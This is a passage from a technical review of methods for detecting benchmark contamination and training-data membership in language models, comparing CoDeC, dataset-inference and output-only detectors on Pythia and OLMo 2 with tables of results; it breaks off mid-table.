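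The effect of contamination also depended on whether the test questions matched the wording and format of the inserted copies. Models trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions could not answer the original questions. When the team inserted WinoGrande questions into the training data in multiple-choice format but tested them as fill-in-the-blank sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

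CoDeC, by contrast, gave high scores to both reworded questions and questions left out of training. If this also happened in pretraining, a high score would not mean the benchmark results were inflated. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned on MMLU while Wei and colleagues scattered questions through a large corpus. But the Hubble models are public, so researchers can run CoDeC separately on the MMLU questions inserted 64 times and those never inserted. Both groups have the same date, topic and format, and the standard model, trained without the insertions, provides a baseline score for each.

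## Retesting the detectors on the Pile's own test split and on OLMo 2 benchmarks

In their main validation of CoDeC, Zawalski and colleagues compared parts of the Pile with newer benchmarks, books and private files, but not with the Pile's own held-out text. Zarzecki and colleagues ran that comparison in June 2026, and CoDeC gave held-out text the same high scores as training text.

They also tested LLM Dataset Inference, which compares a suspect dataset with matching unseen text, and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, which generates the unseen text. The study covered 25 models: four sizes of Pythia, three of OLMo 2, seven medical models and 11 Polish ones. Of the 335 verdicts, 201 (60%) were correct.

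Even 60% overstates how well the detectors did. By the study's labels, 220 of the 335 tests used data that the model had not trained on, so an auditor who always answered "not trained" would have been right 66% of the time.

| Method | Correct verdicts | Correct if the answer were always "not trained" |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 | 96 of 144 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 | 28 of 47 |
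| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | 96 of 144 |

Only LLM Dataset Inference did better, by a small margin. CoDeC's total is a little harsh because Zarzecki and colleagues counted its inconclusive scores, those between 60% and 80%, as errors.

### Training and held-out text from the Pile

The first experiment used Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Zarzecki and colleagues took 2,000 texts from the training split and 2,000 from the held-out split of four Pile subsets: Pile-CC, EuroParl, Hacker News and StackExchange. They chose 2,000 because benchmarks are usually about that small. Each method gave 32 verdicts, half of them on text from the training split.

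CoDeC scored above its 80% threshold on all 16 seen sets and all 16 unseen ones. These are the scores for two of the subsets:

| | 410M | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC, training | 88% | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| Pile-CC, held-out | 84% | 84% | 84% | 86% |
| EuroParl, training | 92% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| EuroParl, held-out | 96% | 97% | 97% | 98% |

With 2,000 texts per set, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1 point, so a gap of 4 points is unlikely to be due to chance. On the smallest model, training text scored 4 points higher than held-out text on Pile-CC but 4 points lower on EuroParl, and training on the texts cannot explain both gaps.

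The gap in CoDeC scores between Pile text and a benchmark like GSM8K was 80 points or more, but almost none of it remains when date, topic and format match. This indicates that CoDeC's AUC of 0.999 came mostly from those differences rather than from whether the model had trained on the text. Zawalski and colleagues write that related but unseen data score noticeably lower than training data, but in these subsets the two score about the same. The result is also consistent with CoDeC's high scores on OLMo's early checkpoints.

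LLM Dataset Inference did much better, with 28 of 32 verdicts correct. It flagged no held-out text and detected the training text from EuroParl, Hacker News and StackExchange at every model size. It missed the Pile-CC training text on all four models, with p-values of 0.95 or higher in Zarzecki and colleagues' table, although they write that it distinguished the splits at all sizes.

Maini and colleagues had detected training text from every subset they tried, at least on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. The smaller models may partly explain the misses. Zarzecki and colleagues also used a simplified version of the method, which may have contributed. It has four scores instead of 52: perplexity, the zlib ratio, and averages over the least likely and most likely 5% of tokens. It has no scores based on edited text, which Maini and colleagues had found mattered for Pile-CC.

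### Why 2,000 texts were too few for Post-Hoc Dataset Inference

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was right only 12 times out of 32, and it missed all 16 seen sets. On Hacker News, it got every verdict wrong, with p-values of 0.32 to 0.45 for training text and 0.006 to 0.049 for held-out text.

The method tests whether membership scores help a classifier to tell real endings from generated ones. With so few texts to learn from, the generator wrote endings that were easy to recognize. Zarzecki and colleagues therefore repeated the test with generated text that Zhao and colleagues had released, from generators trained on nearly the whole of each subset. These are the classifiers' AUCs for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia:

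| | 2,000 texts: text only | 2,000 texts: with membership scores | Full scale: text only | Full scale: with membership scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News, training | 0.899 | 0.914 | 0.525 | 0.591 |
| Hacker News, held-out | 0.899 | 0.930 | 0.570 | 0.577 |
| EuroParl, training | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.509 | 0.575 |
| EuroParl, held-out | 0.887 | 0.893 | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| StackExchange, training | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.540 | 0.574 |
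| StackExchange, held-out | 0.832 | 0.844 | 0.518 | 0.538 |

If a generated ending is clumsy, the text-only classifier might give it a 0.95 probability of being generated and the original ending 0.05. The gap is then 0.90, so membership scores can widen it by at most 0.10, however well the model has memorized the original. If the generated ending is convincing and the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, the gap is only 0.04, and membership scores can widen it by up to 0.96.

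Membership scores also helped on unseen text, as they did in Zhao and colleagues' own tests. In the small experiment, they raised the AUC by 0.031 on held-out Hacker News text, twice the gain on training text. This is consistent with the reversed verdicts on Hacker News.

With the full-scale text, the method was right 23 times out of 32. It flagged no held-out text, and it detected the Hacker News training text on all four models and the EuroParl training text on three. It still missed Pile-CC and StackExchange at every size, although Zhao and colleagues had detected both on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia.

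The amount of text is therefore not the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues removed a different share of outliers for each model size, while Zarzecki and colleagues clipped 2.5% at each end for every size. The generated endings probably differed in length too, since Zarzecki and colleagues generated 128 tokens at a time and Zhao and colleagues used snippets of at most 64 tokens, including the beginning. A longer ending gives a classifier more text to use, so some of the improvement at full scale may come from shorter endings.

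Most benchmarks had far too little text for the full-scale version. The GSM8K test set, with 1,319 questions, was too small even for the version with 2,000 texts.

### Three benchmarks on OLMo 2

The second experiment used the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Zarzecki and colleagues tested the training and test splits of GSM8K, MMLU and DROP, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning about a paragraph. They labelled only the GSM8K training split as seen. The verdicts below are in order of model size, and "yes" means the method flagged the data as seen.

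| Data | Study's label | LLM Dataset Inference | Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, training | seen | yes, yes, yes | no, no, yes | yes, no, no |
| GSM8K, test | unseen | no, no, no | not run | yes, yes, unclear |
| MMLU, training | unseen | yes, yes, yes | no, no, no | no, unclear, no |
| MMLU, test | unseen | no, no, no | no, no, no | no, no, no |
| DROP, training | unseen | yes, yes, yes | no, no, no | yes, no, no |
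| DROP, test | unseen | no, no, no | no, no, no | yes, unclear, no |

LLM Dataset Inference made six errors by these labels, all on the training splits of MMLU and DROP. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test questions differ in difficulty, style or construction, and that the method responded to this difference. They did not run a text-only classifier to check, but their Polish results support this explanation. The method flagged the training split of an alignment dataset on all five Polish base models, although developers use alignment data only later, when they turn a base model into an assistant.

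If the method can flag a training split for this reason, its correct result on GSM8K needs checking as well. In the study's tests on commercial models, LLM Dataset Inference flagged the GSM8K training split on models from the Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 families but on none of the three Gemma 3 models. If a difference between the splits were the only cause, the method should have flagged the training split on Gemma too, so the result depends at least partly on the model.

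Zarzecki and colleagues also infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on the GSM8K training set. This inference is weak, because the same method did not detect the training split of MedQA-USMLE, a set of medical exam questions, in any of the seven medical models that they label as trained on it.

OLMo 2 offers a better control because the Allen Institute also released checkpoints from before mid-training, when it added the GSM8K training split. If LLM Dataset Inference flagged that split on one of these earlier checkpoints, the cause would probably be a difference between the splits. The same comparison would work for MMLU and DROP.

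Post-Hoc Dataset Inference correctly classified 13 of the 15 sets it could handle, the best rate of the three methods. But the study labeled 12 of those 15 sets as unseen, and the method classified 14 as "not trained". Its only detection, the GSM8K training split on the largest model, had a p-value of 0.06, which counts only because Zarzecki and colleagues had raised the threshold from 0.05 to 0.1.

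CoDeC's results on GSM8K are the most worrying. Its score for the training questions was 86% on the smallest model, 56% on the middle one and 17% on the largest, while its score for the test questions was above 80% on the first two and between 60% and 80% on the largest. An auditor of the 7-billion-parameter model would conclude that it had been trained on the test questions but not the training questions, which is the reverse of what the developers report.

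Zarzecki and colleagues note that training splits did not score higher, but don't explain the reversal. In Zawalski and colleagues' survey of the same two splits, the training split scored higher on every Qwen 2.5 model. Differences in question formatting may explain the disagreement, since Zawalski and colleagues found that added labels can lower a score even for known training data. Until someone finds the cause, comparing the scores of two splits is not a safe way to tell which one a model has seen.

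Scores also fell with model size on DROP, but not steadily on MMLU, where the middle model scored highest on the training questions. On GSM8K, the largest model scored lowest even though it had trained on the questions more often than the smaller models, so less contamination does not explain its lower score. Walsh and colleagues used their mathematics data once in the mid-training of the two smaller models. The 13-billion-parameter model is the average of four runs, three of which used the data twice and one four times.

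### Did OLMo 2 train on MMLU or DROP?

The ranking of the methods on OLMo 2 depends on whether the model trained on the MMLU and DROP training questions. If it did, the six verdicts counted as errors for LLM Dataset Inference were correct, and the method was right in all 18 cases. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference would fall from 13 correct verdicts to 7, and CoDeC from 9 to 6.

One reason to doubt them is that the mid-training data includes FLAN, a large collection of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions. FLAN makes up about a sixth of the mix for the 7-billion-parameter model. That model's score on DROP also rose from 40.7 to 60.8 during mid-training, although training on similar questions could have the same effect.

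The available evidence nevertheless favours the study's labels, more clearly for MMLU than for DROP. *The Flan Collection* (2023) lists MMLU among the benchmarks kept out of FLAN's training data and used for evaluation. Walsh and colleagues also filtered FLAN before using it. They removed any document that shared 10% or more of its n-grams with a training, validation or test question from any benchmark in their evaluation suite, which includes MMLU and DROP. This limit is far stricter than MIMIR's 80%. Even if FLAN contained DROP questions, the filter should have removed exact copies, though not all paraphrases.

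DROP questions could also have entered the training data by other routes. Web pages make up most of the pretraining data and about half of the mid-training mix, and the filter for FLAN did not cover them. The instruction-tuned models that Zarzecki and colleagues tested also went through a further training stage based on the recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024), whose fine-tuning data includes 89,982 FLAN prompts. The Tulu 3 team removed prompts that overlapped with its evaluation suite, but checking only for evaluation questions would leave a benchmark's training questions in the data. The filter on the mid-training data therefore does not rule out that OLMo 2 trained on DROP questions, though none of this shows that it did.

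Another problem with MMLU is that Zarzecki and colleagues do not say which file they used as its training split. The benchmark's makers wrote only a few example questions per subject, and the large training file distributed with MMLU consists of questions from other benchmarks. The study probably used the large file, because the example questions would have been too few for these tests. If so, the "training" and "test" questions come from different sources, and a method that assumes their text matches would probably fail. The accuracy of the "unseen" label would then depend on whether OLMo 2 trained on those other benchmarks.

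OLMo 2's training data is public, so researchers can search it for benchmark questions. In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) used a similar search to find historical documents that OLMo 2 had not seen, so that they could test the model on them. They considered existing detectors too unreliable for this. They searched the full training data for every sentence in 20,686 documents and labelled 21% of the documents as seen.

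A search can produce wrong labels too. Sui and colleagues labelled a document as seen if its sentences had at least 100 matches in total. A document could therefore be labelled as seen because it contains one stock phrase that appears on 100 web pages, while a 50-sentence letter that appears once in full would have too few matches. Long documents are also more likely to reach the threshold, and those labelled as seen were on average about 3.5 times as long as the rest. For benchmark questions, a better rule would require most of a question to match within a single training document.

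### Similar data and leaked test questions

Zawalski and colleagues could reply to the results on the Pile that they count training on similar data as contamination. Held-out Hacker News threads, for example, are very similar to the threads in the training data. By this definition, all 32 of CoDeC's verdicts on the Pile were correct, not just 16.

The definition also covers the GSM8K test questions. OLMo 2's mid-training data contains the GSM8K training questions, a rewritten version of each one, and 7,924 synthetic examples made by changing the numbers in them. It also contains about 6.5 billion tokens based on synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K, more than 2,000 times as much text as the training split.

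But even the broad definition doesn't explain the low scores. OLMo 2 13B trained on the GSM8K training questions several times and on a huge number of imitations of them, so its score of 17% is a miss by any definition. Zawalski and colleagues' explanation for low scores on large models explains little here, because their own validation included several larger models.

The two teams largely agree on how scores vary across kinds of data. On Pythia, Zarzecki and colleagues also found much higher scores for the Pile than for benchmarks. On OLMo 2, pretraining sources scored highest on average, followed by post-training datasets and then evaluation benchmarks, although scores overlapped across the three groups. The teams disagree about whether a high score on held-out text is an error.

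If CoDeC gives a high score to a model trained only on a benchmark's training split, that is an error for an auditor who needs to know whether the test questions leaked. Developers often train on the published training split, as Walsh and colleagues openly did with GSM8K. This practice is accepted, whereas training on the test questions makes the benchmark score invalid. If CoDeC gives high scores in both cases, an auditor could accuse a developer who followed the rules.

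Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer trained on the test questions. On the Pile, CoDeC flagged 16 of 16 seen sets and 16 of 16 matching unseen ones. If it also flags leaked questions and merely familiar ones equally often, a high score leaves the probability at 10%. A low score is also weak evidence that the developer didn't train on the questions, because CoDeC gave a score of just 17% to questions that OLMo 2 had certainly seen.

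Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using CoDeC only to compare models, and LLM Dataset Inference only with unseen text that matches the suspect data. A benchmark's makers could provide such text by withholding a random share of the test questions from publication. An auditor could then compare the published questions with the private ones, and neither the model's familiarity with the format nor a difference between the splits would cause a false alarm.

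## Repeating the CoDeC validation with text output alone

CoDeC needs the probability a model assigns to each token, which many commercial services do not provide. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea in *Uncovering the Tells* so that it needs only the next token the model writes. On 11 models with public training data, their detector ranked seen datasets above unseen ones with an average AUC of 0.952. They also reran CoDeC and three older detectors on a new selection of datasets, and all four scored lower than in the original validation.

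### Counting changed predictions

The auditor gives the model a text up to a chosen position and checks whether it continues with the right token. The auditor then repeats the query with other texts from the same dataset in front. The result is +1 if the context turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it turns a right one into a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The score for a dataset is the share of changes that hurt:

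score = (changes to wrong) / (changes to wrong + changes to right)

Like CoDeC, this detector treats a high score as a sign of training, but it counts positions instead of texts and draws its context from similar texts instead of random ones. For each text, Lau and colleagues take 100 tokens from each of the three texts in the dataset that share the most vocabulary with it. On two small models, this raised the AUC for single texts from 0.716 with random contexts to 0.817.

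Context changes the prediction at only about one position in ten, so querying every position would waste most of the calls. The detector therefore looks for positions where the context reveals the correct token. For each token, it finds the longest run of tokens that ends there and also occurs in the context. It skips the first ten tokens of the text, drops runs shorter than two tokens and queries the 16 positions with the longest runs. The team calls this rule "longest common subsequence", although a subsequence can usually have gaps and these runs have none.

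Suppose the ferry sentence continues with "It left the harbour again at dusk", and the context contains "The trawler left the harbour at dawn".

| Token | Longest run shared with the context | Length | Queried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | none | 0 | no |
| left | left | 1 | no |
| the | left the | 2 | yes, second |
| harbour | left the harbour | 3 | yes, first |
| again | none | 0 | no |
| at | at | 1 | no |
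| dusk | none | 0 | no |

If the model continues "It left the" with "island" on its own and with "harbour" after reading the context, that position counts as +1.

Lau and colleagues illustrate the score with two patent extracts on the 410-million-parameter Pythia. For the extract from the Pile, adding context corrected 2 predictions and made 11 correct ones wrong, a score of 85%. For the extract from 2025, it corrected 10 and made 1 wrong, a score of 9%. Scoring a dataset takes at most 3,200 calls, with 100 texts, 16 positions per text and two queries per position. Choosing positions at random takes about three times as many calls to reach the same AUC.

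The score depends partly on how predictable the text is, because context can make a prediction wrong only if the model was right without it. Suppose the model is right at 12 of 16 positions in one text and at 4 of 16 in another, and context is equally likely to change any prediction. The expected scores are then about 75% and 25%, even if the model trained on neither text. Predictability is not the whole explanation, though, since the model's accuracy without context gave an AUC of only 0.791 on the base models with the same number of calls.

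### Results on base and post-trained models

Nine of the base models trained on the Pile and two on Dolma. The seen data was 13 Pile subsets or six parts of Dolma. The unseen data was mostly newer benchmarks, news, reviews, books, patents and ArXiv papers. These are the AUCs for whole datasets:

| Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B | 0.977, 0.964, 0.977 | not tested |
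| Pythia 410M | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.950 | not tested |
| RWKV-4 430M | 0.973 | not tested |
| RWKV-4 3B | 0.959 | 0.964 |
| RWKV-4 14B | 0.968 | 0.982 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.859 | not tested |
| OLMo 7B | 0.910 | 0.859 |

On each OLMo model, a single seen dataset accounts for the lower result. The reported totals imply 13 unseen datasets for OLMo, so a 5% false-positive rate allows no false alarms. At that rate, the detector caught five of the six seen datasets on both models, so those five scored higher than every unseen one. To produce the reported AUCs, the sixth must have scored below about 11 of the 13 unseen datasets on OLMo 1B and about 7 on OLMo 7B. With so few datasets, the uncertainty is large, and the 95% interval for OLMo 1B runs from 0.538 to 1.

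Post-training barely changed the results except on OLMo 7B, where the drop amounts to about four more misordered pairs out of 78. This is encouraging because CoDeC failed completely on the heavily post-trained GPT-OSS 20B, but the models here had much lighter post-training.

Three other output-only detectors did worse. One, which measures how much of a text a model reproduces word for word when given the preceding 50 tokens, had an average AUC of 0.732. SA-MIA, which compares whole generated continuations with the original, reached 0.562.

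The third, SimMIA, from *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026), reached 0.674. It samples up to 100 candidates for each next word and measures how close they are in meaning to the real word, then repeats this with unseen text before the passage and compares the results. Yi and Li had validated it on single passages from WikiMIA and the strict version of MIMIR. In both datasets, a classifier can largely separate training members from non-members without using the model. On MIMIR's GitHub files, SimMIA had an AUC of 0.837 with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, slightly below the 0.860 that Meeus and colleagues got from word counts alone.

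### Why CoDeC and the older detectors scored lower

The middle column below averages the original results over the nine models that both studies tested.

| Detector | Original, all 13 models | Original, nine shared models | Rerun, 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDeC | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| zlib ratio | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.759 |
| Min-K% | 0.785 | 0.776 | 0.599 |
| Loss | 0.757 | 0.740 | 0.585 |

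The choice of models cannot explain the gap for loss. If the nine shared models had kept their original average of 0.740, the overall average would be at least 0.605, even if the other two had an AUC of zero.

The datasets are a more likely cause. Zawalski and colleagues included their own files, such as a chat log and a meeting transcript, among their unseen data. Lau and colleagues left these out and added ArXiv papers, BBC news and patents from 2025, which are much closer to the training data. Chat logs and transcripts are probably hard to predict, so dropping them would remove some cases that are easy for a loss-based detector. The seen data changed too. The new set for the Pile adds sources such as court opinions, patents and grant abstracts, and drops the narrow collections of music articles and licence comments.

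Sample size probably matters less. Lau and colleagues used 100 texts per dataset for their own detector, compared with 1,000 in the original CoDeC study. If they also used 100 for CoDeC, its scores would be noisier, but rarely by enough to close the gap of 20 points or more between most seen and unseen datasets in the original study.

The choice of context could also matter. Zawalski and colleagues found that similar context lowers the scores of both seen and unseen data but leaves the gap between them mostly unchanged. Lau and colleagues do not state which context, how many texts or how many random seeds they used for CoDeC, so we cannot tell how much of the drop from 0.999 to 0.961 came from the data and how much from the settings.

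Lau and colleagues' detector looks better than CoDeC at a 5% false-positive rate, catching 89.3% of the seen datasets to CoDeC's 69.8%. But no model had more than 17 unseen datasets, so this rate allows no false alarms and the result depends on the highest-scoring unseen dataset. When they also set each model's threshold using the other models' unseen datasets, the difference almost disappeared. Their detector caught 116 of 129 seen datasets and CoDeC caught 110, and each wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones.

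### Later-dated text from the same domain

Jan Dubiński and Sebastian Cygert worked on both this study and the earlier one by Zarzecki and colleagues. In the earlier study, CoDeC flagged the Pile's held-out text as readily as its training text. The new study does not repeat that test. Lau and colleagues prefer later-dated text from a related domain and argue that held-out splits are "ill-suited for corpus-level contamination" because they share so many phrases with the training text that memorization is hard to tell from generalization.

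For single texts, the reported AUC is 0.930 for StackExchange posts from the Pile against GSM8K, 0.761 for the same posts against MATH 500, and 0.896 for GitHub code against HumanEval. These pairs are not closely matched, since forum threads look very different from school arithmetic problems, and GitHub files look little like short programming exercises.

The Pile's patents and the 2025 patents are a much better match, but the study gives no AUC for that pair. The detector mistook the 2025 patents, the unseen dataset most like a part of the Pile, for training data on six of the 11 models. These were six of its nine false alarms. Even so, the Pile's patents probably scored higher than the 2025 patents. On seven of the nine Pile models, 12 of the 13 seen datasets scored above every unseen one, and the one the detector missed was usually ArXiv.

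That would be modest evidence that training had an effect, but the patents still differ in date. New patents describe new technology, and Duan and colleagues found that later publication dates alone can raise a detector's AUC.

The argument against held-out splits depends partly on how the score is defined. Lau and colleagues define it as a measure of how similar a dataset is to the training corpus, so held-out text should score high and cannot serve as a negative example. But they also propose using the method to check copyright compliance, which depends on whether a model trained on particular works.

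Matched text can also be a useful control despite shared phrases. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training of OLMo 2 1B with some of the data replaced. They matched documents by source, length and difficulty to form 7,814 pairs, then tossed a coin to decide which document from each pair to insert. The reference model came from the Allen Institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order except for the replacements.

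For documents inserted once, 13 pairs were enough to detect training with 80% power at the 5% level. Using the public checkpoint from before mid-training as the reference required 87 pairs. The documents entered late in training, which may have made them easier to detect, and most auditors have no such reference model. But the result shows that training can leave a measurable difference between closely matched texts, which a detector misses if it gives both the same score.

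### Does the score follow training or differences between texts?

Lau and colleagues tested for distribution shift in two ways. They first trained a text-only classifier on words, word pairs and short strings of letters, leaving out one dataset at a time. It separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.718, well below the detector's 0.952. This is only weak evidence that the detector does not rely on distribution shift, because the classifier is tested on a dataset unlike those it was trained on and may miss differences that affect the detector. The team notes that such a test cannot show whether a detector exploits differences between the texts.

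The second test addresses that. The team fine-tuned the 410-million-parameter Pythia for four passes on GSM8K, on MBPP (a set of short Python problems), on both, or on neither. A text-only classifier separates GSM8K from MBPP perfectly.

| Fine-tuned on | GSM8K score | MBPP score | AUC between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 7% | 6% | 0.511 |
| both | 63% | 60% | 0.529 |
| GSM8K only | 53% | 7% | 0.949 |
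| MBPP only | 7% | 64% | 0.960 |

The texts are the same in every row, so only the fine-tuning can explain why the scores change. A larger experiment supports this. The team fine-tuned 14 models on random selections from 16 newer datasets, for one pass each and with four selections per model. The detector's AUC fell from 0.952 in the main validation to 0.858, but stayed far above chance. CoDeC reached 0.951. The zlib ratio fell to 0.550, which suggests that much of the ratio's earlier success came from differences between the datasets.

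These tests answer the objection that the detector merely separates different kinds of text. They do not show whether it can identify the specific texts used in training, because the researchers did not score GSM8K questions left out of the fine-tuning. CoDeC gave high scores to left-out MMLU questions after similar fine-tuning, and this detector may well do the same. A fairer test would fine-tune on a random half of GSM8K and compare the detector's scores on the two halves.

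In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, inserting an ArXiv paper into the training data raised its average log-probability per token by 0.0232 more than that of its left-out partner. But ArXiv papers that the team never inserted also gained 0.0421, apparently because the model had trained on other inserted papers. Familiarity with the kind of text therefore had nearly twice the effect of training on the paper itself. A detector could follow exposure closely in the GSM8K and MBPP test by measuring mostly this familiarity.

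### Commercial models

Lau and colleagues also tried the detector on five models through commercial interfaces and treat the results as exploratory. They consider the scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 unreliable. Without context, both models replied as an assistant about 93% of the time instead of continuing the text, and produced the correct token at only about 1% of positions.

Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did continue the text, but data they had probably trained on scored close to data from 2026. For DeepSeek-V3, for example, Wikipedia text from the Pile scored 42% and Reddit posts from 2026 scored 48%. The team concludes that output alone cannot prove that a model trained on particular data. It also expects the method to become less sensitive as models improve, because the context can change few predictions when a model already predicts most tokens correctly.

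## OLMo-Detect: matched comparison text across three training stages

A held-out split from the same source as the training text isn't always available, and filtering one can make it a poor match for that text. For *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi and colleagues at the University of Melbourne (not the team that introduced Min-K%) instead first collected text that OLMo 2 had not trained on, then searched its training data for similar text. The best of 18 detectors reached an average AUC of only 0.68, and much of that came from a few sets of maths problems.

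### Finding unseen text from the same source

The benchmark covers nine domains: four from pretraining, two from mid-training and three from post-training. For some sources, the comparison text came from held-out files, such as the test questions of GSM8K and MATH. For others, it came from data that OLMo 2's developers had not used, such as leftover conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs.

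Text the developers left out is a poor match for the training text when they kept only the best material. In three domains, the team therefore used what they call boundary sampling, taking unseen text that narrowly failed the developers' quality rule and seen text that narrowly passed it.

| Domain | Developers' rule | Unseen text | Seen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline (web pages) | quality score of at least 0.01811 | average score 0.01809 | average score 0.01811 |
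| StarCoder (code) | most frequent word at most 30% of the file, top two at most 50% | just over a limit | just within a limit |
| Stack Exchange | at least 3 votes for the question and 5 for the answer | one vote short on one count | 3 votes for the question or 5 for the answer |

The matched texts are therefore unusual examples of the training data. A random sample of the accepted web pages has an average quality score of 0.131, about seven times that of the matched pages. In a random sample of the accepted code, the most frequent word makes up about 9% of a file, compared with 29% in the matched files. The StarCoder results come from these repetitive files and may not hold for ordinary code.

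The team then searched OLMo 2's whole training corpus for each candidate's 13-grams, using a separate index for each model size. Their search tool, infini-gram, keeps a sorted list of every position in the corpus, so it can quickly look up a phrase of any length. They kept a candidate only if under 20% of its 13-grams occurred in the corpus. For a text with 188 overlapping 13-grams, this filter allows at most 37 to occur there, while MIMIR's looser filter allows 150.

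Every held-out ArXiv paper and AlgebraicStack file failed this test, so the team dropped both domains. Shared formulas and standard code could explain some failures, but because every candidate failed, it seems likely that many of these "held-out" texts had entered OLMo 2's training data through another source. That weakens Fu and colleagues' near-chance results for OLMo 2 on AlgebraicStack, since some files labeled "unseen" may have been in the training data.

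### Matching the seen text

For each domain, the team looked for a set of training texts with the same number of texts as the unseen set, almost the same number of tokens, similar vocabulary and, where dates were available, similar dates. They measured the mismatch as

mismatch = JSD(p, q) + (|μ₁ − μ₂| + |σ₁ − σ₂|) / σ₂

Here p and q are the token frequencies of the seen and unseen sets, μ₁ and μ₂ are their average dates, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of those dates. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two sets have identical token frequencies and 1 when they have no tokens in common. Without dates, only the first term is used.

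The number of possible sets is far too large to try them all, so the team used simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck:

1. Start with a random set of training texts of the right size.
2. Propose swapping one text in the set for one outside it.
3. Until the total is within 250 tokens of the target, accept only swaps that bring it closer.
4. After that, reject any swap that leaves this range. Accept one that lowers the mismatch, and accept one that raises it by d with probability e^(−d/T).
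5. Lower T slightly after each swap accepted in step 4, and stop after 10 million proposals.

T starts at 0.001. At that value, the search accepts about 37% of swaps that raise the mismatch by 0.001 and less than 1% of those that raise it by 0.005. As T falls, the search accepts such swaps less often.

Even a held-out file needs matching, because its text can differ in date from the training text. In peS2o, a collection of academic papers, the held-out papers date from around December 2022, while a random sample of the training papers has an average date in early 2014. After matching, the average dates of the two sets are one day apart.

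### How well the groups match

On average, 5.31% of an unseen text's 13-grams occur in the training corpus, and no domain averages more than 9.31%. A text-only classifier based on word counts had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52 in every domain, averaged over model sizes. The unseen texts match the training texts much better than in the strictly filtered version of MIMIR, where a similar classifier reached an AUC of 0.78 on PubMed Central.

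The classifier is a weaker check than it looks, because it uses word counts and the search had already matched the two groups' word frequencies. It could miss a difference in phrasing, which the filter could have caused because the team applied it only to the unseen texts. A seen text may contain many phrases that also appear in other training documents, which would lower its loss even if the model had not memorized that text.

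On peS2o, most detectors score close to 0.50, but EM-MIA, which compares the texts in a set with one another, averages 0.69. In OLMoMIA, EM-MIA did well only when the seen and unseen texts differed in topic, so the matched peS2o papers may still differ in a way that word counts don't reveal.

The filter can't have had much effect on GSM8K. The benchmark has 1,319 test questions, and the team excluded 200 that OLMo 2's developers had used during development. The final set has 1,040 of the remaining 1,119, so the filter removed at most 79.

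### Results for 18 detectors

The team tested instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Fifteen of the detectors need no labelled examples. These are the average AUCs for a selection of them:

| Detector | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zlib ratio | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| DC-PDD (adjusts for how common each token is) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
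| Min-K% | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Loss | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| CAMIA | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| CDD | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| ReCaLL | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| All 15 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The zlib ratio, one of the oldest scores, outperformed every newer one. At a 5% false-positive rate, it detected 28% of the training texts on average, but only 13% of those in the pretraining domains.

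The zlib ratio's small lead may come partly from text length. At the same average loss, a text that compresses to 800 bytes gets half the ratio of one that compresses to 400. The team matched the average length of the two groups but not the spread. If the typical seen text is somewhat longer than the typical unseen one, and a few very long unseen texts bring the averages level, the ratio would separate the groups by length alone.

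The other three detectors learn from labelled examples. The best was the supervised version of CAMIA, which matched the zlib ratio's average AUC of 0.68 when it was trained on texts from the test domain. When it was trained on the other eight domains instead, its AUC fell to 0.61. The same change lowered the AUC of MIA-Tuner, which trains a short numerical prompt to make the model classify a text, from 0.55 to 0.49. FSD fine-tunes the model on unseen texts and measures how much another detector's scores change. On average, it made every detector worse.

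Training supervised CAMIA on 50% of each domain's texts instead of 10% raised its AUC by only 0.04 to 0.06. The poor transfer is a bigger obstacle for anyone auditing a closed model, because they won't have examples from the right domain labeled as seen or unseen.

An auditor may not know which domain a text belongs to. When Shi and colleagues pooled equal numbers of texts from all nine domains, the zlib ratio's AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.59. Ordinary CAMIA stayed at 0.62, the best result in that setting.

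### Curated maths is the exception

Results differ widely between kinds of text, which the overall averages don't show. The third column gives the average for the eight detectors with an overall AUC of at least 0.60.

| Subset | Stage | Eight best detectors | zlib ratio | Copies |
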